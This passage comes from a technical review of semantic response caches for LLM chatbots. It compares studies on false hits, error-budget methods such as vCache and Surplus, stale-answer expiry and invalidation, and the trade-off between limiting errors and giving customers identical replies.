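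Regmi and Pun (2024) report the most favourable figures in *GPT Semantic Cache*. They stored 8,000 questions and answers about Python programming, network support, shipping and shopping, then generated 2,000 test questions on the same subjects. At a threshold of 0.8, 1,322 of these were hits. GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, judged 1,265 of the hits correct, which leaves 57 false hits, or 4.3% of hits and 2.9% of all questions. According to the paper's summary, more than 97% of hits were correct, but only network support reached that level, at 97.3%. Python programming had the lowest share, 92.5%.

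Regmi and Pun, InfoQ's team, and Kulkarni and colleagues all tested the same embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The model itself therefore can't explain why their results differ so much:

| Test of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Threshold | Test questions | Wrong share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regmi and Pun | 0.80 | Generated on the same subjects as the stored ones | 4.3% |
| InfoQ, experiment 4 | 0.70 | Wordings of FAQs already in the cache | 6.7% |
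| InfoQ, experiment 1 | 0.70 | The same wordings, with an empty cache at the start | 31.7% |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | 0.55 | First messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, no identical texts | 96–97% |

Nobody should run the cache in the last row. Kulkarni and colleagues chose its threshold to compare ways of managing a full cache, and it is far below the 0.80 to 0.95 common in cloud services. They had also removed identical messages, which would have been the easiest correct hits. However, the two InfoQ rows have the same threshold and test questions, and the wrong share still differs by a factor of almost five because the caches had different contents.

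The studies also differ in how they judged whether a match was correct. InfoQ's team knew which FAQ each wording came from and could check the answers directly. The other three groups used language models as judges and gave them different instructions. Kulkarni and colleagues told theirs to reject a match if the stored answer could mislead or leave out something the new question specifically asks for. They acknowledge that they had no human verdicts to compare with the model's.

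DeepSeek V3 had the looser task of judging whether two questions would have similar answers. It accepted "what are some popular chinese apps right now" as a match for "what are some popular apps in china", although an app can be Chinese and popular mainly abroad. It also accepted two wordings of a question about what day it is, although an answer stored yesterday would be wrong today. A stricter standard might have put the share of bad hits in Zou and colleagues' test above 30%.

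InfoQ's 4.9% is the closest available estimate for a help desk with a fixed list of approved answers, though it omits questions outside the list. Zou and colleagues' 30% is more relevant to an open-ended chatbot that stores whatever people ask, but they used a small embedding model, and newer ones may do better.

### Paraphrases that miss

Most of this research treats a false miss as a minor problem. Gill and colleagues argue that after a false miss the question goes to the model automatically, so the user need not do anything, whereas after a false hit the user has to notice the error and ask again. Their main score therefore gives more weight to whether hits are correct than to how many paraphrases the cache catches.

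That reasoning holds if the cache is meant to save money, but a false miss defeats the purpose of giving everyone the same answer. False misses were also more frequent than false hits in InfoQ's final experiment. With Instructor-large, the cache sent 22.4% of the questions to the model even though it contained an approved answer to every one. If ten customers asked the same question in ten different ways, about seven would receive the bank's approved answer and two would receive a newly generated one. In roughly four out of ten such groups, one customer would receive the answer to a different question.

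The false-miss rates in the other tests are somewhat lower or about the same. MeanCache missed 22% of the repeated questions and GPTCache 15%, while the company-data system missed 7 of its 54 paraphrases, or 13%. GPTCache missed fewer than MeanCache but had more than twice as many false hits.

InfoQ's second experiment found the same trade-off within one embedding model. Raising the threshold for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B from 0.7 to 0.8 cut wrong cached answers from 34.2% to 13.4% of all questions. But the share of questions sent to the language model for a new answer more than doubled, from 19.2% to 43.6%, and right cached answers fell slightly, from 46.6% to 43.0%.

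False misses are also harder to count in a running system. An operator can sample hits from the logs and have somebody check each question against the answer it received. Baral and colleagues point out that a miss leaves no such pair to check. To decide whether a miss was a mistake, somebody has to check whether any stored question would have fitted, which in the worst case means comparing the new question with the entire cache.

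## Can the share of wrong stored answers be kept under a chosen limit?

In tests, newer semantic caches have mostly kept the share of wrong answers below a chosen limit. They do this by sending many questions to the model even when a stored answer would have worked, so a repeated question can still get a different reply.

The limit, called an error budget, is the largest share of queries that an operator allows to receive a wrong stored answer. With a budget of 1%, at most 100 of 10,000 queries may get one, counting all queries and not only cache hits.

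### Why one threshold is not enough

In *vCache*, Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested a semantic cache on 45,000 short classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is friendly. The average similarity scores for matches with right and wrong stored answers were 0.84 and 0.85, so the score alone was almost useless for telling them apart. The best similarity threshold also varied between stored entries, from 0.71 to 1.0.

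Questions in the shoe shop could also need different similarity thresholds. Almost any rewording of "When do you open?" can share one answer, so a low threshold would do. "Can I return shoes I have worn once?" needs a high threshold because similar questions, such as the same one about sale shoes, have different answers.

The overlap is probably smaller for ordinary customer questions than for reviews, because two reviews of similar crime series can share most of their vocabulary and still need opposite labels. The comparison also covers only matches that the cache checked by calling the model, not those it rated reliable enough to serve directly.

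Another weakness of a fixed threshold is that its error rate changes as the cache fills. On 150,000 web searches, a cache with a threshold of 0.99 had given wrong answers to 1.7% of all queries by the end, and the rate was still rising. In the banking study, a fuller cache made fewer errors because the team had loaded the right answers. On an open stream of questions, each new entry can also be wrongly matched to a later question.

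### A rule for calling the model

Schroeder and colleagues' system, vCache, replaces the threshold with a probability. Let δ be the error budget, p the probability that the stored answer fits the new question, and q the probability that the cache calls the model anyway. The model's answer counts as right by definition, because "correct" here means agreement with the model. The customer therefore gets a right answer with probability

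q + (1 − q)p

This has to be at least 1 − δ. Subtracting p from both sides gives q(1 − p) ≥ 1 − δ − p, and therefore

q ≥ (1 − δ − p) / (1 − p)

With a budget of 1%, the rule gives these results:

| Probability that the stored answer fits | Calculation | How often the cache must call the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.04 / 0.05 | 80% |
| 0.98 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 50% |
| 0.995 | −0.005 / 0.005 | Never |

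The software draws a random number for each question to decide whether to serve the stored answer. In the first row, 20% of customers get the stored answer and it is wrong for 5% of them, so 1% of all customers get a wrong stored answer. The rule serves a doubtful answer less often without making it more reliable, so a customer who receives it still has a 5% chance of reading something wrong.

### How the cache learns the probability

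vCache estimates p separately for each stored entry, with an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(s − t)))

Here s is the similarity between the new question and the stored one, t is the similarity at which the stored answer has a 50% chance of fitting the new question, and γ sets how steeply the curve rises.

The software collects data for the curve each time it calls the model. It compares the new answer with the one stored for the closest question, and records how similar the two questions are and whether the answers agree. It compares one-word answers as text and asks a language model whether longer ones are equivalent, which can happen in the background. If the answers disagree, the software stores the new question and its answer as a separate entry.

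An entry with few comparisons gives an unreliable curve, so vCache uses a pessimistic value of t. Suppose the best estimate for the returns question is t = 0.85, with γ = 50, and a new question scores 0.95. The curve gives p = 0.993, so the cache can always serve the stored answer under a 1% budget. If the entry has only a few comparisons and the pessimistic value is 0.90, p falls to 0.924 and the cache calls the model about 87% of the time. (These numbers are invented, and vCache also lowers p slightly in case even the pessimistic value is too hopeful.)

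Schroeder and colleagues prove that vCache stays within the chosen limit if two assumptions hold. The first is that questions arrive independently from a distribution that does not change. A shop breaks this assumption whenever it starts a sale or launches a product. The second is that the sigmoid describes how similarity relates to correctness for every entry. The curve had the right shape in a test that pooled all entries. However, they show results for only two single entries, the ones with the most comparisons (42 and 33), so the paper does not show whether the curve fits a typical entry. The proof also treats the comparisons as correct, although for longer answers they depend on a language model's judgement.

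In experiments, vCache stayed within its budget. These results come from prompts based on Chatbot Arena:

| Method | Wrong stored answers, share of all queries | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.99 | 2.5% | 37% |
| Fixed threshold of 0.97 | 5.2% | 67% |
| One learned rule for all entries, budget 2% | 1.3% | 14% |
| vCache, budget 2% | 0.5% | 41% |
| vCache, budget 5% | 2.0% | 54% |

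vCache had more hits than the 0.99 threshold and a fifth of the errors. The hit rates themselves are no guide to real traffic, because the researchers took 3,500 real prompts and had a small model write up to 23 paraphrases of each. For customer support they suggest a budget of about 0.5%.

### Using more of the budget

In the table, vCache used only a quarter of its 2% error budget. That is safe, but the model answered many questions that the cache could have handled. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) found that vCache used between 12% and 55% of its budget on three sets of questions in random order, with budgets of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

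They give two reasons. First, vCache learns about each entry separately, and it served no hits from an entry until that entry had at least four comparisons. Between 33% and 64% of its decisions concerned entries with fewer. Second, vCache applies the error budget to each question separately. A match with a 0.1% risk uses a tenth of a 1% budget, and vCache cannot use the rest for another question.

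The Surplus system pools both the evidence and the budget. When a call to the model confirms that a stored answer fits a new wording, Surplus can add that wording to the same group, and all wordings in a group share their comparisons. A new group starts from an average over similar groups. Surplus could therefore answer "credit card for very bad credit" with the answer stored for "credit cards for horrible credit", even though that entry had no comparisons of its own. vCache sent the same question to the model.

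Surplus gives each match a risk score and sorts the matches into 48 bins by score. It estimates how many wrong answers each bin would add, then opens bins, starting with the safest, until the expected total approaches three-quarters of the budget. It repeats this calculation every 100 queries.

In a hypothetical example, 2,200 of 10,000 queries have a possible match, the error limit is 1%, and both systems' risk estimates are exact. Surplus sends a random fifth of the matches in open bins to the model as a check, so it answers only the other 80% from the cache.

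| Matches | Wrong if served | vCache serves | Surplus serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 800 |
| 500 | 4% | 125 | 400 |
| 400 | 12% | 33 | 320 |
| 300 | 30% | 10 | 0 |
| **Total served** | | **1,168** | **1,520** |
| **Wrong answers** | | **17** | **58** |

Surplus serves more stored answers here because it accepts more errors. Both systems stay below the 100 wrong answers allowed.

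The random checks, which Cui and colleagues call audits, show whether the stored answer would have been right. Surplus serves four answers for every one it audits, so each error found in an audit represents about four that reached customers. Surplus keeps a running estimate of these errors and compares it with the error budget earned so far. If the estimate exceeds the budget, Surplus closes the riskier bins.

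Cui and colleagues prove that the audit estimate is right on average, whatever order the questions arrive in, but it can be far off in a single run. If 75 wrong answers reach customers in 10,000 queries, the estimate will typically be off by about 19 in either direction. The proof covers only this estimate, so the evidence that Surplus as a whole stays within its error limit is experimental.

### What a 1% budget allows

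Cui and colleagues replayed five streams of questions. Three were in random order: Chatbot Arena prompts with paraphrases, classification tasks, and 120,000 web searches. The other two, which tested changing traffic, were classification tasks sorted by category and a mix of several datasets called Combo. The table shows the results for a 1% error limit. The last two columns are calculated from the error and hit rates that Cui and colleagues report.

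| Stream | Hit rate, vCache | Hit rate, Surplus | Budget used, vCache | Budget used, Surplus | Wrong share of hits, vCache | Wrong share of hits, Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 16.4% | 25.5% | 12% | 52% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Classification | 17.4% | 25.5% | 50% | 63% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Web searches | 3.5% | 6.9% | 41% | 66% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Sorted classification | 38.9% | 36.4% | 37% | 65% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
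| Combo | 7.6% | 9.5% | 41% | 64% | 5.4% | 6.7% |

On web searches, both systems kept wrong answers below 1% of all queries, but about one stored answer in ten was wrong. The limit allowed this because so few queries received stored answers (hits). To protect the people who receive them, an operator would have to set the limit as a share of hits instead.

The hit rates on web searches are also very low. Surplus doubled vCache's rate but still sent 93% of searches to the model. Thirty percent of all searches had no equivalent in the stream and could never have been hits, but many of the other misses could have been. On the three randomly ordered streams, a threshold chosen for each entry with full hindsight would have produced at least four times as many hits as vCache within the same budget.

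A stricter definition of a right answer lowers the hit rate further. On one ordering of the Chatbot Arena stream, Surplus's hit rate was 25.5% and vCache's was 16.4% under the benchmark's own labels, but they fell to 4.8% and 3.0% when a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged the matches. Cui and colleagues also report that the labels for web searches were more lenient than human reviewers, so the wrong share of hits on the web search stream would be higher by a human standard than the table shows.

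### When the questions change

A simpler way to keep wrong answers under the limit is to set one threshold using a sample of questions. This method is called conformal risk control. In Cui and colleagues' version, the cache sends the first 10% of questions to the model and records which stored answers would have been right. It then picks a fixed threshold that keeps errors in the sample within the limit, with a correction for the sample's size. The method has a mathematical guarantee as long as the later questions resemble the sample.

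On the sorted classification tasks, the threshold calibrated for a 1% error budget led to wrong answers for between 11.4% and 12.5% of all queries. Presumably the first tenth contained so few categories that almost any match was right, which made a loose threshold look safe. A shop that calibrated its cache in a quiet month could have a milder form of this problem once a sale began.

vCache kept learning and stayed within the 1% budget on that stream. It even had more hits than Surplus there. At a budget of 2%, however, it overspent by 13% on average and by 43% in its worst run.

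Surplus was the only method that stayed within the budget in all 15 combinations of stream and budget, using at most 84% of it. vCache stayed within it in 14, the calibrated threshold in 12, a fixed threshold of 0.99 in 10, and Krites, which reuses matches that a judge has approved, in 6. Surplus's designers ran this comparison themselves, although they fixed Surplus's settings beforehand on separate data.

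Either the account or the comparisons from calls to the model was enough to keep Surplus within the budget when Cui and colleagues switched off its use of the other. With both off, it exceeded the budget by up to 23% on the sorted stream.

### Better checks on a match

Budget rules work with whatever matches the cache finds, so better matching should allow more hits for the same risk. *MVR-cache* (Noshad, Zheng and Wu, 2026) keeps vCache's rule but compares questions piece by piece. A small trained model splits each question into segments. The software then scores each segment against its best match in the other question, in both directions, and averages the scores. A segment such as "I bought them in the sale" therefore counts separately instead of being averaged into the whole sentence.

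Noshad and colleagues report up to 37% more hits than vCache at the same error limit. The 37% gain came from a web-search test that stored every question, including those already answered from the cache. When Cui and colleagues ran the published code on web searches with a 1% error limit, the hit rate rose only from 3.0% to 3.2%. The method also needs 3,000 prompts with known answers to train the splitting model. Its theoretical argument assumes that the scores of right and wrong matches follow bell curves of the same width.

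Another option is a reranker, a model that reads the new question and a stored one together instead of comparing two embeddings computed separately. Baral and colleagues tested ten rerankers with nine embedding models, using the same measure as before. Without a reranker, the embedding models averaged 0.383, and the best scored 0.445. Only two rerankers beat that average, with 0.403 and 0.390, and none improved on the best embedding model.

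More training data didn't help. One reranker scored 0.290 after training on about a million pairs, and its successor scored 0.171 after training on 40 million. Baral and colleagues attribute such results to how a reranker's scores compare across questions. A reranker can put the right candidate at the top of every list and still score a wrong match for one question above a right match for another. When that happens, no single threshold separates right matches from wrong ones.

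*Cortex* (2025) describes a cache for information that AI agents fetch from outside sources. A small judge model checks whether each cached candidate answers the new question. Raising the judge's threshold reduces false hits but also rejects some usable matches.

SafeCache, the system in *Beyond Query Similarity* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026), uses a judge only for doubtful cases. It lists the conditions under which a stored answer holds and compares them with the facts of the new request. If the shop's stored answer applies to full-price shoes and the customer mentions a sale, the contradiction blocks direct reuse. SafeCache returns the stored answer for clear matches, sends borderline ones to the judge, and has the model answer the rest. The operator limits both the share of reused answers that are wrong and the number of calls to the judge.

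On 3,225 test pairs, many of them with similar questions in changed circumstances, SafeCache correctly reused an answer in 40.2% of cases, and 0.4% of its hits were wrong. The most accurate alternative, a strict setting of vCache, correctly reused an answer in 38.5% of cases, and 0.8% of its hits were wrong. With fixed thresholds from 0.70 to 0.90, between 10% and 21% of hits were wrong. SafeCache's limit is a target rather than a guarantee, since some of its hits on the test pairs were wrong even though Pan and colleagues had chosen a setting that produced no wrong hits on the calibration data.

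### Adapting the stored answer

In *TweakLLM*, Cheema, Aamir and colleagues (2025) assume that similarity matching will never be accurate enough. They tested GPTCache with rerankers on pairs of Quora questions that people had labelled as duplicates or not. At a threshold of 0.70, precision, the share of hits that were real duplicates, was about 0.9. Raising the threshold to 0.97 increased precision to 0.97 but lowered recall, the share of real duplicates that the cache caught, to about 0.2.

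Their system therefore adapts a stored answer before serving it. When a new question scores at least 0.7, a small, cheap model receives the new question, the stored question and the stored answer, and rewrites the answer to fit the new question. In the tests, GPT-4o wrote the original answers and Llama 3.1 8B adapted them. If someone asks why something is bad and the cache holds an answer about why it is good, the small model can correct the mismatch.

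A survey of students produced 175 usable responses covering 120 questions. For the closest matches, with similarity scores of 0.9 or more, participants rated 82.6% of adapted answers satisfactory, compared with 77.4% of GPT-4o's own. In side-by-side comparisons at all levels of similarity, GPT-4o received 213 votes, while 274 went to either the adapted answer or a draw. Because the 274 votes include draws, they don't show that participants preferred the adapted answers. The satisfaction ratings also don't measure correctness, since a student may be satisfied with a wrong answer.

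A panel of three GPT-4o judges was less favourable. On the Quora questions, they rated the adapted answer at least as good as one GPT-4o had written from scratch in 46.1% of the closest matches and 32.9% of those with similarity scores between 0.7 and 0.8. The judges may favour their own model's style, but the drop at lower similarity suggests that the small model does worse when an answer needs larger changes.

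### Error control works against identical replies

All these methods treat a call to the model as the safe choice, but each call can also produce a different answer.

Under vCache's rule with a 1% budget, a stored answer with a 98% chance of fitting reaches half of the customers who ask that question in the same words. The chance that two customers in a row both receive it is 25%, or 4% if the answer has a 95% chance of fitting. Surplus audits a fifth of the matches even in its safest bin, so the chance that ten customers in a row get the stored text is at most about 11%. In SafeCache, a borderline question can get the stored answer at a quiet time and a new one at a busy time, once the allowance of calls to the judge has run out.

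vCache also does least for the questions on which the model itself varies. Suppose the model says in 80% of its answers that worn shoes can be returned and in 20% that they cannot, and the cache holds the more common answer. Even when customers repeat the question word for word, a new answer agrees with the stored one only 80% of the time. vCache treats each disagreement as an error by the cache, so p settles near 0.8 and the rule calls the model for 95% of these customers. Each contradictory answer also becomes a new entry in the cache.

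TweakLLM has a different problem, because the small model writes a new reply for every cache hit. It runs at its default temperature, and the system stores only the large model's answers, so two customers who send the same paraphrase can receive different adaptations. Its instructions are to write "without any indication that it has been adapted or repurposed", so customers can't tell that they are reading different versions of one answer. However, Cheema and colleagues suggest returning the stored text unchanged when the question is identical to a stored one.

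An exact-match cache in front of any of these systems would do the same for word-for-word repeats. Paraphrases would require a change to vCache, which currently sends the customer the model's new text even when it agrees with the stored answer. The shop could instead wait for the comparison and serve the stored text whenever the two agree. With p at 0.95, 96% of customers would then read the same text instead of 20%, and the error rate would stay at 1% by vCache's own definition. The shop would still pay for the model calls, and customers would wait slightly longer.

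With Surplus, the shop could run the audits in the background and give every customer in an open bin the stored answer. The audits would still measure the error rate, but they would no longer stop a fifth of the wrong answers from reaching customers, so Surplus would have to open fewer bins.

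## When does a stored answer go out of date, and how is it withdrawn?

A stored answer that fits the question can still go out of date. Outside events can make it wrong, as when a postal strike delays the shoe shop's deliveries. The shop may also change its own rules, for example by cutting the return period from 30 to 14 days, or it may replace the model while the cache keeps serving the old model's answers.

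The best remedy depends on whether the shop knows about the change. It knows when it rewrites its returns policy, and usually when it switches models, so it can delete the affected answers at once. But the cache receives no signal when a postal strike begins, so the shop has to guess how long an answer about delivery will stay true.

### Outdated answers in public services

In June 2025, journalists asked the chatbot of Cal Fire, California's fire protection agency, whether a wildfire in San Bernardino County was contained. According to The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025), the chatbot replied that the "latest" update put the fire at 50% contained. That update was six days old, and the fire was by then 85% contained. The chatbot draws on the agency's websites, and the article does not say whether a response cache was involved.

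Old source pages can have the same effect. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026) describes a case from the UK's Department for Business and Trade. An AI summary in Google's search results gave the cost of setting up a charity as £40 by post or £13 online, but the fees had been £124 and £100 since 1 February 2026. The main government page was correct, but the summary had used a neglected government page that happened to mention charities.

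Prepared replies also need upkeep. TIGTA (2026), the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, recommended that the IRS fix broken links and inadequate responses in its collections chatbot. TIGTA had raised the problem a year earlier and lists the recommendation as open.

### Expiry after a fixed time

The simplest protection is a time to live, which limits how long the cache may serve an answer. AWS suggests 24 hours for documentation and policies, 12 to 24 hours for product information, 1 to 4 hours for general replies, and 5 to 15 minutes for prices and stock levels. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a separate time for each category, because stock-market data goes out of date within minutes and programming patterns within months. Microsoft requires operators to choose a time and provides no default.

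A fixed time limit often keeps an outdated answer too long and discards correct answers to the same question too soon. If the shop stores an answer at 8:59 and changes its policy at 9:00, a 24-hour limit means it keeps giving the old answer for almost another day. If the policy changes twice a year, the same limit discards about 180 correct answers for every outdated one, and each time the model writes a new reply that may differ from the last.

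AWS's sample code adds a random delay of up to an hour to each expiry time, so that answers stored together do not all need replacing at once. During that hour, one customer can receive the old returns rule while another, who worded the question differently, receives the new one.

Some databases keep expired entries for a while. Barking Iguana warns that Amazon's DynamoDB may take a few days to delete them, so the cache has to check the expiry time at every lookup.

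### How FreshCache sets the limit

*Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) replaces the fixed expiry time with an estimate of risk. Its system, FreshCache, is for chatbots that search the web and have a model write an answer from the pages they fetch. FreshCache sorts questions into five classes by how quickly the relevant pages change. Each class has a half-life, the age at which stored content has a 50% chance of having changed.

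If a stored item has age t and its class has half-life h, the estimated probability that it is out of date is

P = 1 − 2^(−mt/h)

The multiplier m is 1.5 for finished answers, which makes FreshCache more cautious about them. FreshCache reuses an item only if P is no higher than a limit ε. Solving for the age gives

t ≤ h × log₂(1/(1 − ε)) / m

For answers, ε is 10%. Since log₂(1/0.9) is 0.152, an answer may be served for 0.152/1.5, or about 0.10 half-lives.

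FreshCache also stores the list of links from each search and the text of each page. These have looser limits (20% and 35%) and lower multipliers (1.2 and 1.0), so FreshCache can reuse them for longer:

| Class | Typical content | Half-life | Answer reusable for | Links reusable for | Page text reusable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeless | Historical facts, definitions | 22 days | 2.2 days | 5.9 days | 13.7 days |
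| Slow | Company facts, policies | 16 days | 1.6 days | 4.3 days | 9.9 days |
| Medium | News, financial facts | 15 hours | 91 minutes | 4.0 hours | 9.3 hours |
| Fast | Live scores, prices | 3 hours | 18 minutes | 48 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| Real-time | Traffic, weather | 30 seconds | Never | Never | Never |

The half-life for real-time questions is an assumption. The other half-lives come from repeated visits to web pages, which explains why even "timeless" content has a half-life of only 22 days. A page about a historical event may get a new layout while the event's date stays the same, and FreshCache then discards a correct answer after about two days.

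When an answer is too old, FreshCache tries to reuse the stored links. This saves a search, but the system fetches the pages again and the model writes a new answer. Reusing page text saves only the fetching, and the model still writes a new answer. Customers get identical replies only when FreshCache reuses a finished answer.

### How FreshCache compares with other systems

Mansoor and colleagues built a benchmark of 8,072 questions, with 2,000 in each class except real-time, which had 72. Paraphrases brought the total to 31,201. They fetched the top pages for the questions at the start and again after 1 hour, 12 hours, 24 hours and 7 days. They counted a cache hit as stale if the main text of any of its source pages had changed.

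| System | Stale hits, 1 hour | Stale hits, 24 hours | Searches avoided, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic cache with a fixed time for each class | 16.2% | 14.9% | 72% |
| The same, adjusted for how often each website changes | 9.4% | 13.5% | 48% |
| Fixed times, halved if the question mentions time | 9.6% | 14.9% | 63% |
| vCache with a 10% error budget | 4.4% | 7.2% | 47% |
| SCALM, which groups questions and favours popular entries | 3.6% | 5.2% | 96% |
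| FreshCache's three stores with fixed times | 16.0% | 23.1% | 99% |
| FreshCache with guessed half-lives | 8.2% | 2.2% | 98% |
| FreshCache with fitted half-lives | 2.6% | 3.3% | 98% |
| FreshCache with a neural network | 2.0% | 0.1% | 97% |
| Perfect knowledge of which pages changed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99% |

vCache's result is unsurprising, because its rule estimates whether an answer fits the question and ignores the answer's age. After 24 hours, 2.3% of its hits on timeless questions were stale, compared with 10.8% on fast ones. FreshCache with fitted half-lives ranged from 1.5% to 5.4% on the same classes.

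For this comparison, Mansoor and colleagues fitted the half-lives to only the one-hour data, so that the 24-hour data would be a fair test. The guessed half-lives did better than the fitted ones at 24 hours, so the fitting itself did not clearly help.

The neural network estimates the risk from 25 features, including the age of the entry and how often the website has changed before. Its 0.1% figure covers all 31,201 questions, apparently including those used for training. In the 24-hour test, it reused finished answers for only 13% of questions, compared with 33% under the fitted half-lives, so most of the 97% saving came from reusing links.

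A bigger problem with the comparison is that the stale rate would count a cached answer as a success as long as its page stayed the same, even if the answer belonged to a different question. FreshCache avoided 97% of searches, making only about 900 for a benchmark with several thousand different questions. If the cache started empty, as it did when each class was tested separately, it must have answered many questions with material found for a different one. The similarity threshold for answers was only 0.40, backed by a check that both questions name the same people and things. In a test of 20 mismatched pairs, the check blocked 15 but let through pairs such as "Who did King Oedipus marry?" and "Which Beatle produced Life of Brian?", which had a similarity of 0.948.

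### What a changed page says about the answer

Many page changes do not affect the answer. Mansoor and colleagues used a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to classify 396 cases in which a page had changed within 24 hours. It classified 34.3% of the changes as making a stored answer wrong. The share was 4.5% for timeless questions, about 20% for slow and medium ones, 33.3% for fast ones and 67.0% for real-time ones. FreshCache never stores answers to real-time questions, and without those questions the overall share falls to 75 of 305, or about 25%.

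In a separate test with 250 questions, the researchers compared answers written from the old and new versions of the pages. Only 17.2% of page changes led to a wrong answer, so they describe their stale rates as an upper bound on wrong answers.

Counting changed pages can also miss errors. Some live scoreboards blocked the researchers' software, so it could not record their changes. An answer can also become wrong when nobody updates its source, as in the charity case, where the page still listed the old fee.

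Results were much worse on two outside sets of questions, for which the researchers knew whether the correct answer had changed. On EvolvingQA, the neural network version reused answers for 15.6% of questions, and 29.2% of those answers were outdated and wrong. On DailyQA, which compares answers from consecutive days, it reused almost nothing. The half-life version answered 25.1% of the DailyQA questions from the cache, and 16.3% of those answers were outdated and wrong. These results are based on the answers themselves, so they are a better guide than the 0.1% figure to what customers would experience. Mansoor and colleagues recommend the half-life version when questions differ from the training data.

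FreshCache can also check with a web server whether a page has changed before fetching it again. This rarely helped. Of 53 servers that seemed to support such checks, only 11.3% confirmed that the page was unchanged, and most of the rest sent the whole page.

### Deleting answers when a document changes

A shop whose chatbot answers from the shop's own documents can delete stored answers as soon as it edits a document. AWS's sample code searches the stored questions for a keyword and deletes the matches. A search for "return" would miss "Can I send back worn shoes?" Mistral AI's *Semantic cache* describes tools for deleting either one named part of the cache or all of it. This is more thorough, but it also discards answers that are still correct.

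A cache can withdraw answers more precisely if it keeps an index of which documents each answer depends on. *FinCacheServe* (Zeng and Jin, 2026) does this for questions about company filings. When a filing changes, the system updates the filing's version number and deletes every answer that used it. Before reusing an answer, the system also checks that the version recorded with it is still current. This should catch an answer that the model began writing before the filing changed and the cache stored just afterward.

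In a test of 208 requests during which filings changed, a cache that relied only on a time to live produced 46 outdated outputs, while FinCacheServe produced none. The time-to-live cache served only 27 stored answers, so the model must have newly written at least 19 of the outdated outputs, using old passages kept in a separate store. Deleting stored answers is not enough if the chatbot also keeps copies of the source text.

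In a larger test of 544 requests, FinCacheServe produced 126 outdated outputs without deletion and none with it, and avoided 53% of model calls either way. But Zeng and Jin count an output as outdated when its recorded sources differ from the current ones, which is the same condition the system checks. They point out that an answer can pass this check and still be factually wrong.

A user's permissions can change even if the document does not. tianpan.co (2026), a blog for software developers, describes a user who loses access to a shared document and then asks about it. A search would correctly leave the document out, but the cache can return a stored answer before any search takes place. A version check would not help, because the document has not changed.

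### Checking the sources before each reuse

An index cannot link an answer to a document that did not exist when the answer was written. If the shop adds a page about Christmas returns, no stored answer lists it as a source, so none is deleted. To catch such cases, the chatbot has to search its documents for every question and compare the results with the stored answer's sources.

Shah (2026), in *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a cache that does this. It serves a stored answer only if the questions are similar, the retrieved passages overlap, their versions match, and most of the answer's words appear in the new passages. Shah changed numbers in the source documents and asked earlier questions again, with 200 queries for each of two datasets:

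| | HotpotQA, no checks | HotpotQA, all checks | mtRAG, no checks | mtRAG, all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries answered from the cache | 62.0% | 0.5% | 56.5% | 2.0% |
| Queries given a wrong stored answer | 35.0% | 0.0% | 51.5% | 1.5% |

The checks removed nearly all wrong stored answers, but mainly because they left almost no stored answers to serve. On mtRAG, which consists of longer conversations, the cache answered four queries, three of them incorrectly.

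Outdated documents caused only some of the errors, because Shah also counts answers that the model had already got wrong when they were stored. When questions were repeated word for word and the documents had not changed, 37% of the unchecked cache's hits on HotpotQA and 88% on mtRAG were wrong. After the documents changed, these shares rose to 56% and 91%, so the changes made little difference on mtRAG.

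Removing the version check raised the share of queries with wrong stored answers by at most 0.1 percentage points on average. The word comparison caught the same cases, because a stored answer with an old figure no longer matches the passage.

The checks also rejected many answers whose sources had not changed. For word-for-word repeats on HotpotQA, the share answered from the cache fell from 41% to 4%. Shah attributes this to the version check reacting to differences in the model's wording. But removing that check made replies no faster, while removing the word comparison cut the typical time from 1.05 to 0.74 seconds, so the word comparison seems the more likely cause. Either way, a shop that wanted identical replies would lose most of them.

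### When the model is replaced

Changing a version number in the cache key withdraws old answers without deleting them, because new questions no longer match the old entries, which eventually expire. Another post on tianpan.co (2026) recommends including the embedding model's version and a fingerprint of the source document in the key. The model's version matters because similarity scores are meaningless when one index mixes embeddings from different models.

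A document's fingerprint changes with any edit, so if the shop corrects a spelling mistake in its returns policy, every answer based on that document becomes unreachable. By contrast, the chat model's name may stay the same when the provider updates the model.

Replacing the model does not make its old answers wrong, though FinCacheServe reuses an answer only if the model is the same, and Zeng and Jin count any reuse across models as unsafe. Whether the shop keeps the old answers should depend on why it switched. If the old model made mistakes about returns, keeping its answers would preserve those mistakes. If the shop just wanted a cheaper model, the old answers might be better than the new ones.

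### Refreshing answers in the background

After an answer expires or is deleted, the next customer has to wait for the model. Background refresh avoids this by serving the old answer once more while the model writes a replacement. The shop can also renew its most popular answers overnight, before customers ask for them.

This method suits answers that can safely be slightly out of date, because the customer who triggers the refresh still receives the old answer. If a question comes up only once a month, that answer may be a month old. A second, strict time limit can prevent this. The shop can also avoid needless changes by keeping the old text whenever the new answer agrees with it.

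A refresh cannot correct an outdated source. If the charity summary had been regenerated every hour from the same neglected page, it would still have quoted £40. Di Tunno and Starr's department therefore looked for pages that had no owner, had not been updated in five years and had received fewer than 11 views in that time, and found 150. It took them down and redirected their addresses rather than adding banners to mark them as out of date, because people in its user research had skipped such banners and AI systems might still use the pages.

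## What goes wrong when one stored answer is shared between people and conversations?

A stored answer can be wrong for a customer even when it is up to date and the customer's question matches the stored one word for word. "How do I cancel it?" may refer to an order in one conversation and a newsletter in another, and the right answer to a question about a dose or a tax can depend on who asks. An operator can make the cache compare more than the latest message, give people or groups separate caches, or leave such questions out of the cache. Each of these reduces the number of customers who get the same reply.

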